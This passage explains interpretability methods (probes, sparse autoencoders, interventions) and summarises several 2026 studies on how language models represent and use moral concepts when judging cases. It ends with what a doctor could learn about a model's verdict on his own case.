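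A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into parts. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and approximates each hidden state as the sum of a few of them. Researchers call the patterns features and name them by looking at the texts that activate them most. (These features are unlike the contextual features in COMETH, which have names before anyone trains the model.)

Neither tool shows that the model uses the information. For example, suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the patient consented, and the second is 1 if the doctor gains money. If the model bases its verdict only on the second number, a probe would detect consent perfectly, but changing the first number would never change a verdict.

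To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter a hidden state or some other part of the computation and see whether the output changes. They can remove the information, add more of it or copy it from another text. These interventions can also mislead, since pushing a hidden state far outside its normal range may change the verdict in a way that never occurs in ordinary use.

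Labels on the parts of a model have the same limitation as probes. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons a software tool listed as active on 54 moral prompts, along with another AI system's descriptions of those neurons. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third for trolley dilemmas and ninth for other prompts. The researchers stress that neither the percentage nor the rankings show whether those neurons affected the verdict.

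### Directions for moral concepts

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five concepts from a psychological theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected more than 200 short scenarios for each concept, and did the same for breaches of mere convention as a control.

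For each concept, the researchers averaged the hidden states for scenarios where it was present and subtracted the average for the comparison scenarios. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that represents how hidden states change when the concept is present. They then tested the directions on human-labelled Reddit posts that they hadn't used to find them.

The measured separation between concepts is modest, although Yu and colleagues describe the concepts as highly separable. In a typical model before instruction training, a randomly chosen post about authority scored higher on the authority direction than a randomly chosen control post about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each concept using the same posts. All 14 models also had trouble distinguishing loyalty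 from authority.

The interventions gave clearer results. The researchers added a direction to the hidden state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concept, the answers changed almost in proportion to the amount added. But the effects could be small. At the slope reported for the instruction-trained Llama 8B (1.42), an addition one-fifth the size of a typical hidden state would change the average answer by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

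They also pushed along the ten autoencoder features that best matched each concept. In 17 of 20 combinations, this had at least as large an effect as pushing along the full direction. These experiments show that the directions and features can change a model's answers to a questionnaire, but not how much a model relies on them when it judges a particular case.

### Following the reasoning step by step

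Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied the written reasoning of language models in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. Models judged 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including ones based on duties and on consequences. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps more than half the time.

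The researchers trained probes on two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to predict these points from the hidden state at the end of each step. They measured the error with the divergence COMETH uses to compare distributions. The baseline ignored the hidden state and always predicted the usual mixture for that step.

| Model | Baseline error | Best probe's error | Reduction | Best layer, of 81 |
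|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.159 | 0.123 | 22.2% | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.165 | 0.137 | 16.8% | 17 |

The probes worked, but most of the error remained. The model had also just written the step that the points described, so a probe could do well by detecting a word such as "duty" in that text. To find out whether the hidden state reveals anything that a reader couldn't see, the researchers could compare the probe with a classifier that gets only the written step.

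Huang and colleagues then estimated that intervening at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen would be most effective at reducing changes of theory. These layers were far from those where the probes worked best, which supports the distinction between information that a probe can read and information that researchers can change. But Huang and colleagues made these estimates by altering stored hidden states and reapplying the probe, without letting the model generate new text.

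When the researchers did intervene during generation, at layers 63 and 17, the two models responded differently. Before the intervention, both were slightly more accurate when their reasoning stuck to one theory. The intervention increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but changed it from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. These changes are small, and compression might have caused some of the difference, because the researchers used compressed models only for the runs with the intervention.

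### Are there parts for moral judgement?

An intervention can show that part of a model affects moral verdicts, but that part might affect many other verdicts too. Liga, Yu and Magnini tested this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, 2026).

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. Some pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involve prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip, or greeting or avoiding the host at a party. A third group describes only things, such as a good or bad harvest. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 of them.

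Each prompt was an unfinished sentence ending in "is morally" or just "is". The researchers measured how much more probability the model gave to words like "good" and "right" than to words like "bad" and "wrong". They then looked for attention heads that affected this score. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier words.

In each model, the researchers used an earlier set of pairs to select the ten heads that looked most specific to morality, then tested those heads on new pairs to keep the test fair. To test a head, they ran the model on the worse version of a pair but replaced that head's output with its output from the better version. If the score rose, the head carried some of the difference between the two versions.

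### Why the controls mattered

When the researchers compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms in the same sentence frame, the heads had nearly equal average effects on both. A simpler comparison with neutral pairs would have made most heads look specific to morality. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the earlier moral pairs than on neutral ones, but the neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words.

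They also measured each head's share of the total effect. Suppose that copying a head's output changes the score by 0.04 on a moral pair and 0.02 on a pair about manners, and that the effects of all heads add up to 0.40 on the moral pair and 0.20 on the other. The head's share is then 10% for both pairs, even though its effect is twice as large on the moral pair.

Across the 14 models, the selected heads had the same average share for moral pairs as for the other norms. The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Disabling the ten heads had a similar effect on both kinds of judgement:

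| Prompt ending | Preference lost, moral pairs | Preference lost, other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| "is" | 18% | 21% |

(These are medians across the models. Disabling ten random heads removed about 1%.)

The heads also mattered for 400 scenarios that Liga and colleagues took from the ETHICS benchmark rather than writing themselves. Disabling these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling random heads removed 1% to 3%.

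The heads seem to evaluate more than conduct. When the word "morally" was left out, their share was the same for phrases about events such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody does anything right or wrong, as for phrases about breaches of manners or prudence. Their share was smaller for phrases about things, such as the harvest.

The autoencoder features that the researchers first identified as moral responded mostly to the word "morally". When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. When a moral phrase ended in "is" without "morally", they were almost inactive. A researcher who tested only moral phrases ending in "is morally" could have wrongly concluded that the features represented a moral concept.

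The results apply mainly to judgements that a model expresses in evaluative words. When the models chose between options labelled A and B, the selected heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only about half of the models. Many studies of moral judgement, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, use labelled options. Liga and colleagues also tested only short phrases and didn't use the chat format that people normally use with these models.

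### Information that is present but barely used

The models did contain information about which kind of norm was involved. When given a few examples and prompted to complete "is a matter of", they favoured the category that human raters chose 81% to 92% of the time. A classifier also identified the category from the output of the ten selected heads in 83% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

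However, the classifier reached the same 83% with ten heads chosen at random, even though the selected heads affected verdicts far more than the random ones did. The information was available in many places, so finding it in a head reveals little about what that head does.

Liga and colleagues then removed or replaced the direction associated with moral words in eight of the models. In seven of them, this weakened the moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected the other verdicts less or not at all. These models therefore made only slight use of the information that a question was moral.

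This is compatible with the distinct moral directions that Yu and colleagues found. A model can represent theft as a moral matter and a rude remark as a matter of manners, and still use mostly the same parts to classify both as bad.

### What could the doctor learn?

None of these studies explained the verdict on a single case like the doctor's. If researchers adapted their methods to his case, he might get answers like these:

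| Method | Possible answer to the doctor | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the case | Without the inheritance, support rises from 0.40 to 0.90 | Repeated answers to each version |
| SHAP | The inheritance gets a credit of −0.35 | Answers to many versions |
| Simple model fitted to many cases | This language model usually counts financial gain against a doctor | Hundreds of answers to similar cases |
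| Probe | The hidden state contains the information that he inherits | Internal access and labelled examples |
| Intervention on the hidden state | Removing that information changes the verdict | Internal access and controls for side effects |

Changing the case comes closest to answering his question, because it measures the effect of the inheritance on this verdict. It doesn't explain how the language model connected the two. The verdict might have depended on the inheritance as a motive for wanting the patient dead, or simply on the mention of money.

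He can use a fitted model to check whether his case follows the language model's usual pattern, but the pattern may not hold for him. For instance, if Zhang's sum underrates people with one heroic act, it will explain the verdicts on those people poorly.

Examining the model's internals could in principle distinguish between the two explanations of his verdict. Researchers would need to find one direction for suspected motives and another for money, then show that removing only one of them changed the verdict. They would also need controls like those of Liga and colleagues, since a direction that seems to represent suspicion might just lower every evaluation. Telling him which attention heads produced the verdict would help him very little if the same heads would also produce verdicts on unrelated conduct.

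If the doctor used a commercial model, he could probably study only its answers. With 20 answers to each version, the difference between 0.40 and 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the effect of the inheritance would be clear. Detecting an effect of only five percentage points would take roughly 800 answers to each version.
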